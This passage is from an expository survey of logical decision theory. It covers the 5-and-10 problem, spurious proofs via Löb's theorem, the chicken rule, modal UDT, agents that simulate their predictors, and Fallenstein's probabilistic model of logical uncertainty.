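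Steps 1 and 5 require both that a proof exists and that the agent knows enough about its search order to conclude that it will find this proof before a rival one. Otherwise, the same argument would work with the bills swapped: if it is provable that the agent takes $10, then "if it takes $5, it gets $0" is provable, so it takes $10. Löb's theorem would then yield a proof that the agent takes $10 alongside the proof that it takes $5, and Peano Arithmetic would be inconsistent. With the lists above, the swapped argument fails because the agent checks 5 first for the $5 bill, so it records 5 even if "if it takes $5, it gets $0" is also provable.

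Benson-Tilsen works out exactly how the lists determine the choice. With two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse action if the first value on the better action's list is lower than both the worse action's true payoff and the first value on the worse action's list. So if the list for the $5 bill starts with 5, the agent takes that bill and loses $5 whenever the list for the $10 bill starts with anything below 5, even though the starting value looks like a harmless detail of the program.

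*Embedded Agency* uses a different agent. It looks for a proof of any pair of payoffs in which taking $5 is better, takes $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes $10. Let P be "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". If P is provable, a long enough search finds a proof and the agent takes $5. P is then true, because the agent gets $5 and the claim about taking $10 is vacuous. Since this implication can itself be proved, P is provable by Löb's theorem, and the agent takes $5. The search order doesn't matter, because any proof that $5 is better leads the agent to take $5, and it takes $10 only if it finds no such proof. Demski and Garrabrant, who wrote the survey, admit that treating the two options differently is a slight cheat.

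A popular version of the problem leaves out Löb's theorem. In LessWrong's *5-and-10*, an agent reasons that it prefers $10 and so will never take $5. "I take $5" is then false, so it implies any payoff, however high, and the agent takes the $5. Slepnev's 2010 agent can't reason this way. If it proved that it would never take $5, it would take the $5 and make its own theorem false. The LessWrong article notes, however, that an algorithm's vulnerability depends on what it can deduce about itself.

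### A searcher that finds only bad proofs

The agents above search for their own proofs. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev considers an agent that receives a proof from a separate program and checks it carefully before acting:

```
world():
    return 5 if agent(searcher()) is 1, otherwise 10

agent(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof that some action a is best:
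        return a
    otherwise decide in some other way
```

Here "a is best" means that, for some utility u, the world returns u if the agent returns a, and at most u if the agent returns anything else. Action 1 is the wrong choice because it yields 5 and any other action yields 10.

Slepnev's `searcher` goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, the statement that action 1 is best, with u = 5. If X is provable, `searcher` finds a proof, the agent accepts it and returns 1, and the world returns 5. X is then true, because its claim about other actions is an if-then statement whose "if" part is false. So "if X is provable, then X" is provable, and by Löb's theorem X is provable. The agent therefore receives a valid proof that action 1 is best, takes that action, and gets 5 instead of 10.

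In a comment on Slepnev's post (published under the username cousin_it), Nesov explained that `searcher` is an ordinary proof search except that it ignores the natural proofs. It still finds a proof because the agent acts on what it finds. The method also works for any other action whose payoff is easy to prove, so whoever selects the proofs can select the agent's choice.

This is a problem for Dai's plan to leave the mathematics to a "mathematical intuition subroutine". Slepnev concludes that a UDT agent can't rely on a subroutine just because all its arguments are valid.

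### The coherence problem

Slepnev described the underlying difficulty in 2011. As with the red and green buttons, a material conditional is true whenever its "if" part describes an action the agent does not take, and Peano Arithmetic proves every such conditional if the programs halt. Slepnev calls the absurd conditionals "silly" and the sensible ones "serious", and writes that nobody can say exactly how they differ.

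A UDT agent has to give each action a value and choose the action with the highest one. The obvious definition of action a's value, the number u for which "if agent() = a, then world() = u" is true, gives a single number only for the action the agent takes. For any other action, "agent() = a" is false, so the conditional is true for every u and the agent has no definite payoff to compare. Replacing "true" with "provable" doesn't help, because the same conditionals are provable.

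A commenter under Slepnev's 2010 post ran into this problem by writing the agent's goal as an axiom: if taking a yields u, taking b yields v, and u is greater than v, then the agent does not take b. Nesov pointed out that this leads to a contradiction. In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose the agent takes $10. Then "if it takes $5, it gets a billion dollars" is true under the material reading of "if", and the axiom implies that the agent does not take $10. If it takes $5 instead, then "if it takes $10, it gets a billion dollars" is true, and the axiom implies that it does not take $5. On this reading, no choice counts as maximizing.

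Checking whether advice turns out to be true isn't enough to catch bad advice. Another commenter showed this with a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An "evil" probability function assigns 99% to "action 1 yields 1" and 99% to "action 2 yields 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, so both statements are true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1. A scoring rule that penalized only confidence in false statements would barely penalize this function. Slepnev's 2012 example shows that requiring proof isn't enough either.

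### Preferring shorter proofs

The serious conditionals in the 5-and-10 problem have very short proofs because the payoffs are written in the world's code, whereas a spurious proof has to use Löb's theorem. So a commenter under the 2011 post suggested calling a conditional silly if its shortest proof works by refuting its first half or by proving its second half outright.

Slepnev replied that one could tweak the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and the criterion would then fall into a Löbian trap. Any guarantee of good behavior would depend on the exact order in which the agent lists proofs, which nobody knew how to reason about formally.

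In the 2012 post, Slepnev showed that the problem can arise even in an ordinary formal system. Suppose the world runs a long, complicated calculation before it pays out $10. The natural proof that $10 is better must then follow this calculation. The spurious proof stays about as short as before, because it only has to show that the agent never reaches that part of the program. If the long branch paid $0 instead of $10, a spurious proof might lead the agent to the right choice, so a right choice does not show that the agent reasoned well.

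Commenters asked whether a world could also fool an agent that goes through all proofs strictly in order of length, and Slepnev did not know. One commenter constructed a world but conceded that it failed, because it gave no reward to any agent that avoided the supposedly bad action, which made that action the best one. The same commenter then proposed a different world, with a step-by-step proof that it would fool the agent. Slepnev questioned one of the steps, and the exchange ended there. *Embedded Agency* later stated that a hard-to-predict world is enough, since the shortest proof then bypasses the hard part and is spurious. This is an informal observation, so it is weaker support than Slepnev's worked example with the picky searcher.

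The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a more careful version. He conjectured that B is what would really follow from A when "if A, then B" has a much shorter proof than "if A, then not B". In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Sam Eisenstat describes a world where action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if Peano Arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if Peano Arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

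Since Peano Arithmetic is presumably consistent, action 1 would intuitively pay 10. But Peano Arithmetic proves that it would pay 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then Peano Arithmetic is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so Peano Arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 10.
3. Peano Arithmetic can verify that the search succeeds, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that the world pays 10.
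4. The world pays 10 only if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so Peano Arithmetic proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's theorem, it is then inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

Peano Arithmetic does not prove that action 1 yields 10, because if it did, it would again prove its own consistency. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. In another version by Eisenstat, the agent searches only proofs up to some length n. Both conditionals then have proofs, but the wrong one has a proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of n, while every proof of the right one is longer than n.

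Eisenstat thinks the mistake is in step 2, which reasons backward from the agent's action to its cause, the successful search. The step is logically valid, but it is the wrong way to imagine a different choice. Pearl's method avoids this mistake by ignoring the arrows into the variable being changed. Eisenstat knows of no good equivalent for logic.

In *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, Patrick LaVictoire tried to rescue the conjecture by adding the relevant background facts to the premises. If the consistency of Peano Arithmetic is a premise, "action 1 yields 10" follows in a few steps, while "action 1 yields 0" needs a longer proof that uses Gödel's theorem. This gives the right answer in Eisenstat's example, but Eisenstat found another counterexample, and LaVictoire added a note that the new version fails too. Proof length may still be a useful clue in simple worlds,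 but every version precise enough to test has failed as a definition of what would follow from an action.

### Hiding the agent's code or adding chance

Another suggestion is to accept only conditionals that follow from the world's code without examining the agent's code. This works in Slepnev's Newcomb program, but Slepnev objects that in general the agent has to find its own copies. To recognize an unlabeled copy such as `agent2`, it must examine its own code.

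Commenters also proposed giving the agent a small chance of acting at random. Every action would then be possible, so no conditional about an action would be true merely because the agent never takes it. Slepnev answered that the result depends on whether the agent's copies share their randomness.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem expects to take both boxes except in rare random lapses, and the predictor runs a copy of it. If the copy has its own independent lapses, the agent learns nothing about the forecast from taking one box by chance. The opaque box is then equally likely to be full whichever choice the agent makes, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. If a single random variable controls the lapses of both the agent and its copy, a lapse into taking one box comes with a full opaque box, so taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. But whoever ties them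 to the same variable has told the agent where its copies are, which it was supposed to work out for itself.

Slepnev's own 2011 model instead includes Nesov's chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action it proves it will not take.

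## Can an agent that relies on proof protect itself from such proofs?

A spurious counterfactual about an action rests on a proof that the agent will not take that action. Under the chicken rule, also described as "playing chicken with the universe", the agent takes any action it proves it won't take. Doing so would make the proved statement false, so a sound system cannot contain such a proof. Nesov arrived at the rule in April 2011, in the form "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

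### An agent with a halting oracle

Slepnev and Nesov built the rule into the agent of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A halting oracle correctly answers whether any given program will eventually stop. The agent uses it to learn whether a statement is provable, by asking about a program that searches for a proof and stops if it finds one. It then follows three steps:

1. For each action, ask whether Peano Arithmetic proves that the agent will not take it. If so, take that action immediately.
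2. For each action a, find a payoff u for which Peano Arithmetic proves "if agent() = a, then world() = u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Two lemmas show that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The first is that Peano Arithmetic proves the sensible payoffs, which follow from the code of `world` alone, and the second is that it proves no others. If it also proved, for example, that taking one box yields 42, it would prove that the agent does not take one box. The agent would then take one box in step 1, so Peano Arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, this cannot happen, so the agent reaches step 3 with only the two sensible payoffs and takes one box.

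The rule also blocks the argument that led earlier agents to take the $5 in the 5-and-10 problem. That argument depends on showing that if the agent provably takes the $5, then it does take the $5. But if the agent provably takes the $5, it provably does not take the $10, so under step 1 it takes the $10.

The lemma about rival payoffs needs Peano Arithmetic to be sound, not just consistent. Suppose the agent asks about one box first, and Peano Arithmetic proves that the agent will not take both boxes. Peano Arithmetic then proves that the agent acts in step 1. Since the agent doesn't take both boxes, it must take one box there, which it does only if Peano Arithmetic proves that it won't. Peano Arithmetic would therefore prove its own inconsistency. That theorem would be false but would not create a contradiction. Slepnev originally wrote "inconsistent" at this point in his post, and changed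 it to "unsound" after a reader noticed the gap.

Peano Arithmetic cannot prove this lemma. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a system that proves some sentence is not one of its theorems also proves its own consistency, and Peano Arithmetic cannot do that. For the same reason, it cannot prove that the agent gets past step 1. The agent reaches step 2 only if the oracle answers "no" to every question in step 1, and Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that even one of these answers is correct. So although the agent is deterministic, Peano Arithmetic cannot prove what the agent will do.

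The result is a notion of optimality relative to a formal system. If the system proves the utility of each action, the agent takes the action with the highest proved utility. The agent needs no limit on proof length and no list of its own copies. In a comment under the 2011 post, Nesov added that the chicken rule gives every action a consistent theory of its consequences. Since Peano Arithmetic never proves that the agent won't take an action, adding "the agent takes it" as an axiom creates no contradiction. Nesov soon found this less impressive, because replacing the agent with an equivalent program too obscure for Peano Arithmetic to analyze has the same effect. But whoever makes that replacement has to find all the agent's copies first, whereas an agent with the chicken rule makes itself obscure without needing to find them.

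### Testing the highest payoffs first

Benson-Tilsen's theorem is about the agent from the earlier 5-and-10 derivation, which has an oracle but no step 1. For each action, the agent records the first payoff on that action's list that it can prove. Apart from a fixed rule for ties, its choice depends only on the true payoffs and the first payoff in each list.

For any action, the agent can record only the first payoff in its list or the true one. Suppose it records a payoff that comes before the true one. The true payoff is also provable, so Peano Arithmetic proves both and therefore proves that the agent does not take this action. Every payoff for the action is then provable, including the first in the list, so the agent must have stopped at the first and recorded it.

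In the 5-and-10 problem, the starting values have these effects:

| First payoff tested for the $10 bill | First payoff tested for the $5 bill | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | whichever bill the rule for ties favors |
| 7 | 5 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

With 0 and 5, the agent accepts the spurious proof that the $10 bill yields nothing. With 10 and 10, where 10 is the highest possible payoff, it always records 10 for the $10 bill. It records 10 for the $5 bill only if Peano Arithmetic proves that it won't take that bill. If it then took the $5 bill, Peano Arithmetic would have proved a falsehood, so it takes the $10 bill.

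Starting at 7 works only because 7 is more than the $5 bill pays. If the worse option paid $8 and its list started with 8, the agent would choose it over the $10. An agent that knows the possible payoffs, but not which action yields which, has no safe starting value below the maximum. Suppose the action whose list starts lowest has a starting value below some possible payoff y. Another action might pay y, and the agent would then never take the action with the lowest starting value, however much it paid.

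According to Benson-Tilsen's corollary, the only search strategy that guarantees the best choice is to start, for every action, with a value at least as high as any possible payoff. This value can be a symbol for infinity. "If I take this action, my payoff is infinite" is provable only if the agent provably won't take the action, so testing it first amounts to the check in step 1 of the 2011 agent. The corollary applies just to proof-searching agents of this design, in worlds where the payoff depends only on the action.

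### A version in provability logic

Slepnev later restated the theory in provability logic, which studies statements built from simple letters, words such as "not" and "if", and the provability symbol □. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains the translation with a world that pays 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent takes action 1 if it provably yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Let A stand for "the agent takes action 1" and U for "the world pays 10". The two programs then become two equations:

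- U ↔ A
- A ↔ □(A → U)

Substituting the first into the second gives A ↔ □(A → A). A → A is trivially provable, so the right side is true and the agent takes action 1. Because A appears on the right only inside □, a theorem of provability logic guarantees that the equation has a solution and that all its solutions are provably equivalent. A computer can find the solution without an oracle. According to *A primer on provability logic*, a program that computed how two such agents play against each other was fast enough to check the examples in a research paper.

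The general agent, modal UDT, ranks a finite number of outcomes. Starting with the best outcome, it checks each action in turn and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If there is none, it moves on to the next-best outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

Modal UDT has no explicit chicken rule because its search order already protects it from spurious proofs. If Peano Arithmetic proved that the agent won't take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, so the agent would stop in the first round of its search. The agent takes the action it stops at, and since a sound system proves only true statements, it gets the outcome stated in the theorem. Spurious theorems may still exist, but they do no harm. In the example above, Peano Arithmetic proves that the agent takes action 1, so it also proves "if the agent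 takes action 2, it gets 10", but the agent takes action 1 before it would check action 2.

Fallenstein proved that modal UDT can get the best available outcome in every provably fair decision problem if the agent's system includes the right additional true axiom. A problem is fair if the payoff depends only on the action and not on how the agent arrives at it. The axiom can state what each action pays, or it can be a sufficiently strong axiom about consistency. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that modal UDT does at least as well as any other theory of the same logical form if its system can prove what the other theory would choose and what it would get. Neither result gives one fixed agent that succeeds in every fair problem, because a harder problem may require a stronger axiom.

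### Chicken with bounded proofs

No program can correctly determine whether every program halts. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, points out that the standard proof of this uses the same trick as the chicken rule, because a program could use the supposed halting test to predict whether it will itself halt, and then do the opposite. A real agent can search only a finite number of proofs, but that limit alone doesn't protect it from Löb's theorem, since Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for systems with limited resources.

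A finite agent can protect itself by not predicting its choice before making it. Suppose that the natural proofs about payoffs have length at most L, and that the agent goes through proofs in order of length. If it also found a spurious proof of length L or less that gave an action a different payoff, it could combine that proof with the natural one to prove, in slightly more than 2L, that it won't take the action. Nesov therefore has the agent first search somewhat beyond 2L for proofs that it won't take an action, and take the action if it finds one. If the proof system is sound, the agent finds no such proof, so any spurious proof must be longer than L and the agent reaches the natural proofs first. However, the designer has to know L in advance.

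Slepnev removed this requirement in *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012). The agent searches for proofs until it has proved a payoff for every action, and sets L to the length of the longest proof it used. It then looks for proofs shorter than 10^L that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose this agent, facing the $5 and the $10, first finds a spurious proof that taking the $10 yields nothing. That proof has to include facts about the world program, so L is probably greater than the length of the program's code. In a world this simple, the natural proof that taking the $10 yields $10 is short, so its length is well within 10^L. Together the two proofs show that the agent won't take the $10, and the agent then takes it. A sound system can't prove something false, so the agent never finds the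 spurious proof.

One reader asked why the agent needs such a large margin and suggested L + 1 instead. Slepnev agreed that this should work in practice, but found it easier to prove things about an agent with a larger margin. Nesov wanted the accepted proof to be far shorter than any rival, which the rule ensures by keeping rival proofs out of the guarded range.

Even if L is only 100 symbols, this method requires the agent to check proofs of up to 10^100 symbols, which no physical computer could do. The method also fails if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the natural one. Slepnev expected that someone could build a world where this happens but had not yet found an example.

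### Worlds that defeat the rule

Even with an oracle, the agent needs a provable payoff for every action. Suppose a world rewards action 1 if Peano Arithmetic is consistent and action 2 if it is not. Modal UDT can't prove what either action yields, so it takes its default action, which may be the wrong one. Worlds where some payoffs can't be proved often arise in games between players who differ from one another. A commenter under the 2011 post proposed assigning a payoff of 0 to any action whose payoff can't be proved. Slepnev agreed that this would let the agent choose, but would not call the choice optimal.

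The order of the questions in step 1 can cause trouble in these games. Another LessWrong member showed this in 2013, contradicting a reply under the 2011 post which held that the order was irrelevant because a sound system never triggers that step. The example was a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that follow the same three steps. `agent_d` first checks whether it provably won't defect, and `agent_c` first checks whether it provably won't cooperate. As before, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

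1. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything. `agent_d` would then defect in step 1, and `agent_c` would cooperate.
2. Peano Arithmetic can't rule this case out, so its theorems must hold there too. The only payoff it could prove for `agent_d` defecting is therefore 3, and the only payoff it could prove for `agent_c` cooperating is 0.
3. `agent_c` never chooses to cooperate for a payoff of 0, because defecting pays at least 1.
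4. So `agent_d` can't actually get 3 by defecting. If it had proved payoffs for both actions, it would have defected in the belief that it would get 3, and a sound system would have proved a falsehood.

`agent_d` therefore lacks a payoff for at least one action and gives up. Two agents that consider their questions in the same order cooperate. This is a serious defect, because the order of the questions should never affect what the agent does, yet it changes what the agent can prove about the other player.

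The source of the trouble is the way the rule represents an action the agent doesn't take. Peano Arithmetic allows for the action only by allowing for a proof that the agent won't take it, which could exist only if the logic had gone wrong. A world can exploit this. Suppose the $5 bill pays $5, and the $10 bill pays $10 unless the agent provably won't take it, in which case it pays nothing. Modal UDT then reasons as follows:

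1. Suppose it is provable that taking the $10 yields nothing, and suppose that the agent takes the $10.
2. Taking the $5 provably yields $5, so the agent takes the $10 only if it has a proof that the $10 yields $10 or $5.
3. That proof conflicts with the one supposed in step 1, so it is provable that the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. By the terms of the problem, taking the $10 then yields nothing.

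So if it is provable that taking the $10 yields nothing, then it does yield nothing. By Löb's theorem, the claim that taking the $10 yields nothing is therefore provable outright, and the agent takes the $5. A program that takes the $10 without reasoning gets $10, because no sound system proves that it won't. The Troll Bridge problem creates a similar difficulty for agents that use probabilities.

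That world isn't fair in the sense of Fallenstein's theorem, since it reacts to what is provable about the agent. But every decision theory also fails in some fair world. For any given theory, there is a fair world that computes what the theory would choose in that same problem, then pays $10 to anyone who acts differently and $5 to anyone who acts the same. An agent that follows the theory gets $5, and a program that takes the other action gets $10. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because the agent could not have earned more by choosing differently, since the world would have computed that choice too. Fallenstein's theorem still holds, since an agent with a stronger axiom is no longer the one whose choice the world computes.

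A pair of unfair worlds shows a limit on all modal agents. An agent wins in the first world if Peano Arithmetic proves that it takes action 1 there, and in the second if Peano Arithmetic proves that it takes action 2 there. A trivial program can win in either world alone, but no modal agent wins in both. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, every question about provability would get the answer "yes", and the agent would take the same action in both worlds. Proofs that it takes different actions would therefore yield a proof that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

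### When the agent can simulate the predictor

Greater reasoning power can also cost an agent money. Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in April 2010, which Slepnev presented in *Example decision theory problem* (2011), where the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor and learn its forecast, so it treats the content of the opaque box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out by general reasoning that the agent will do this, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent too weak to run the simulation might have received $1 million.

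Patrick LaVictoire's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives two exact cases. Both use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound.

In the favorable case, the predictor searches all proofs in Peano Arithmetic, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to some large length. The agent can prove that the predictor is never wrong, since ZFC proves Peano Arithmetic sound. It can also prove that the predictor will find a proof of the agent's choice, since the agent's search is finite and Peano Arithmetic can prove the outcome of any finite computation. So the agent proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and it takes one box.

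LaVictoire then swaps the two searches. The predictor now has the stronger axioms but a limited search, so Peano Arithmetic can prove the predictor's forecast. If the predictor fills the box, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,001,000, the best outcome on its list. If the predictor leaves the box empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000 and finds nothing better. Either way, the agent takes both boxes. This has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

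A commenter noted that the agent in this second case can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so perhaps it is right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box yields nothing and doesn't prove that it yields a million. The problem remains when the players have more powerful oracles. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* reconstructs it in that setting, using an idea of Jessica Taylor's. A predictor may also be too weak to forecast the agent at all. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes a case where, for this reason, modal UDT does worse than an agent that always takes the same action.

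Nesov suggested applying the chicken rule to the predictor. The agent would take both boxes if it proved, within a set number of steps, that the predictor forecasts one box. If the predictor forecasts one box only after proving that the agent will take one box, the agent could not prove the forecast within that limit. The agent might still prove the conditional it needs, that the predictor forecasts one box if the agent takes one box. Dai asked how an agent could know which parts of the world to make unpredictable in this way. Nesov replied that the post offered several uses of one trick, not a complete algorithm, and listed as an open problem proving that the two players would succeed.

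### Would an agent keep the rule?

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and is unsure whether an agent that could edit its source code would keep the rule. If the agent's logic is sound, the rule never takes effect. But the agent can't prove this, so it can't prove that the rule will never make it take a disastrous action. An agent that thought about this might well prefer a different safeguard.

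The rule also covers only what the agent can prove. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures the number it is about to select, so that a scan of its brain shows that it will select 5. The agent could learn its choice from the scan without triggering the rule. If the rule were extended to such evidence, the agent would have to select another number on seeing the scan, even if 5 were the best choice.

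Benson-Tilsen sees these agents' need for the rule as a reason to study logical uncertainty. An agent that doesn't automatically know everything its beliefs imply might not have to hide its decision from itself to consider a choice it won't make.

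## What changes when the agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements?

Nobody knows the 10^100th digit of π, but most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses this case to illustrate logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a computation returns or whether a mathematical statement is true. The digit is fixed, and anyone with a program for π could compute it given enough time. Similarly, an agent may understand every line of its own source code without yet knowing which action the program returns.

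If the agent gives each possible output some probability, it can calculate an expected utility conditional on each one, so it no longer needs a provable payoff for every action. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a similar need in an agent that has to estimate what an unfamiliar program will do before it has any proof.

### Why ordinary probability leaves no room for this uncertainty

Yuan calls an assignment of probabilities to sentences coherent if it obeys three rules:

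- A tautology, such as "A or not A", has probability 1.
- Equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

These rules force an agent that is certain of the axioms of Peano Arithmetic to be certain of every theorem. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves S. The proof uses only finitely many axioms, so let C be the sentence that joins them with "and". The agent gives C probability 1.

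1. "C and not S" is a contradiction, so its probability is 0.
2. By the third rule, P(C) = P(C and S) + P(C and not S), so P(C and S) = 1.
3. P(S) can't be lower than P(C and S), so P(S) = 1.

Step 1 treats "C and not S" as a contradiction even if proving this would take a trillion pages.

Yuan attributes to Haim Gaifman the theorem that coherent probabilities correspond to a probability distribution over models of the axioms, which are mathematical structures in which all the axioms hold. A sentence that Peano Arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, such as the sentence that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, is true in some of its models and false in others, so a coherent agent may give that sentence a probability of 60%. But the agent must give every theorem a probability of 100%, because theorems hold in every model.

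If the agent's program halts, the statement of what it outputs is a theorem. As *Embedded Agency* points out, a coherent agent that knows its own source code therefore gives its actual output probability 1 and every other output probability 0. To be unsure of its output, the agent has to relax coherence and treat two sentences as equivalent only if it has worked out that they are.

### Fallenstein's logical worlds

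Benja Fallenstein's *A model of UDT with a concrete prior over logical statements* (2012) describes an early model of an agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Fallenstein wanted an agent that could maximize expected utility in cases where a proof-based agent finds no theorem about its payoff.

The model starts with every sentence of arithmetic below a fixed length. A logical world labels each of these sentences true or false, in any combination, so n sentences give 2ⁿ worlds. Fallenstein then takes a fixed list of the first theorems of Peano Arithmetic and removes a world if some theorem on the list is the negation of that world's whole combination of labels. The remaining worlds are equally probable, so the probability of a sentence is the fraction of them that label it true.

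The length limit is 3^^^3 symbols, a tower of powers about 7.6 trillion threes high, and the list has 4^^^^4 theorems, a far larger number. No physical computer could carry out the calculation, but the program for it is short and would eventually finish, so one can prove things about an agent that uses it.

A version of the model with only three sentences, A, "if A then B", and B, shows how it permits logical uncertainty. These sentences give eight worlds. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves all three sentences, and the theorems listed so far refute six of the worlds. One remaining world labels all three sentences true, and the other labels A and "if A then B" true but B false. The agent is certain of the first two sentences but gives B a probability of ½. A coherent agent couldn't do this, because the second world is contradictory. When the list grows to include the theorem that refutes this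 world, the probability of B rises to 1.

The agent also receives a list of the actions it may take on each observation, and a list of world programs. Each world program comes with a probability p that it describes the agent's real situation. On any observation, the agent does the following:

1. List every possible policy.
2. If "my algorithm follows policy m" has probability 0 for some m, do what m assigns to the observation.
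3. Otherwise, take each policy m, world program U and possible payoff u, and find q, the probability that U returns u conditional on "my algorithm follows policy m". The expected utility of m is the sum of p × q × u over all world programs and payoffs.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility, settle ties by alphabetical order, and do what that policy assigns to the observation.

This is a version of UDT 1.1 because the agent compares whole policies. In Dai's example, two numbered copies of an agent earn $10 each if they choose differently. Both copies calculate the same expected utilities for the four policies and break the tie in the same way. If the theorem list determines the payoffs, copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and each earns $10.

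The probability p covers uncertainty about which program describes the world, and the logical probability q covers uncertainty about what a known program returns. The agent needs q because it can't get the same information by running U. The run would never end if U contains the agent, and even a completed run would give the payoff only for the policy the agent actually follows.

Every step of the algorithm is finite, so the agent always returns an action. Peano Arithmetic can prove this and that each world program returns exactly one of its possible payoffs. Fallenstein assumes that these proofs come early in the list. These facts then hold in all the remaining logical worlds, and the values of q for a given policy and world program add up to 1.

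### Why the chicken step never takes effect

Step 2 is a chicken rule for probabilities, which protects step 3 from dividing by zero. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, the agent never acts in step 2:

1. One logical world labels every sentence correctly. A sound system can't refute that world, so it stays on the list of remaining worlds and has a positive probability.
2. Suppose the agent acts in step 2 because policy m has probability 0. The check doesn't depend on the observation, so the agent would do what m assigns on every observation.
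3. "My algorithm follows policy m" is then true, and the correct world labels it true.
4. So m has a positive probability, which contradicts the supposition.

Each policy therefore has at least one remaining world that represents it, so every conditional expectation in step 3 exists. However, the agent follows only one policy, so the worlds that represent the others are mathematically impossible. They remain only because the theorem list is too short to refute them.

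The rule may be weaker in other probabilistic models, such as one Benson-Tilsen considers in which an agent can also assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. In that model, taking any action that has probability 0 may guarantee the other actions only an infinitesimal probability, smaller than every positive real number.

### The $5 and the $10 again

In the 5-and-10 problem, we can sort the logical worlds by the bill the agent takes and the payoff it receives. Four of these pairs are enough to show how the agent's choice depends on which theorems are on the list. In the last column, the list doesn't settle the payoffs, and the numbers are hypothetical shares of the remaining worlds.

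| Bill taken | Payoff | If the list settles the payoffs | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | remains | 0.4 |
| $5 | $10 | removed | 0.1 |
| $10 | $0 | removed | 0.3 |
| $10 | $10 | remains | 0.2 |

If the list settles the payoffs, only the pairs (5, 5) and (10, 10) remain. The agent then expects $5 conditional on taking the $5 and $10 conditional on taking the $10, so it takes the $10. The relative probabilities of the two pairs don't matter. Even an agent that was 99% sure of taking the $5 would value the $10 bill at $10, because it receives $10 in every world where it takes that bill.

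With the shares in the last column, the two conditional expectations are:

- for the $5 bill, (0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.5 = 6
- for the $10 bill, (0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10) / 0.5 = 4

The agent takes the $5 bill and receives $5 instead of the $6 it expected. It learns nothing about what it would have received for taking the other bill.

The original world program is so simple that Fallenstein's list would settle its payoffs at once, so the second case needs a world program that runs a calculation too long for the list before it pays. An agent that doesn't know what a bill is worth can reasonably decline it, so taking the $5 is not in itself irrational, but the source of the estimate is suspicious. This agent in fact takes the $5, so every world in which it takes the $10 is impossible. The ratio of 0.3 to 0.2 comes from counting false statements that the list has not yet refuted, and nothing in the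 definition connects that count to what the bill would pay.

Fallenstein chose equal weights "for lack of a better idea" and was unsure whether they were useful. The results may depend on how one encodes sentences as strings of symbols. For a decision problem about distant digits of π, Fallenstein would instead have used a prior that simply assumes sensible probabilities for the digits. In a world that rewards one action if Peano Arithmetic is consistent and another if it is not, a proof-based agent falls back on its default action. Fallenstein's agent can still use its probabilities to weigh the two possibilities, though it may weigh them badly.

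### What happens as the theorem list grows

More theorems seem the obvious remedy for bad estimates. Take the agent that chose the $5 on the shares above, and suppose that someone later recalculates its conditional expectations with longer and longer lists, keeping the proportions among the remaining pairs the same:

| Remaining pairs | Expected payoff given the $5 | Expected payoff given the $10 |
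|---|---|---|
| all four | $6 | $4 |
| (5, 5), (10, 0), (10, 10) | $5 | $4 |
| (5, 5), (10, 10) | $5 | $10 |
| (5, 5) | $5 | undefined |

The third row has the right values. But the fourth row eventually follows, because it is also a theorem that the agent takes the $5. The probability of taking the $10 is then 0, and the expected payoff given the $10 is 0 divided by 0. The order of the theorems also matters, because if the list refuted (10, 10) before (10, 0), the $10 bill would appear to be worth nothing just before its value became undefined.

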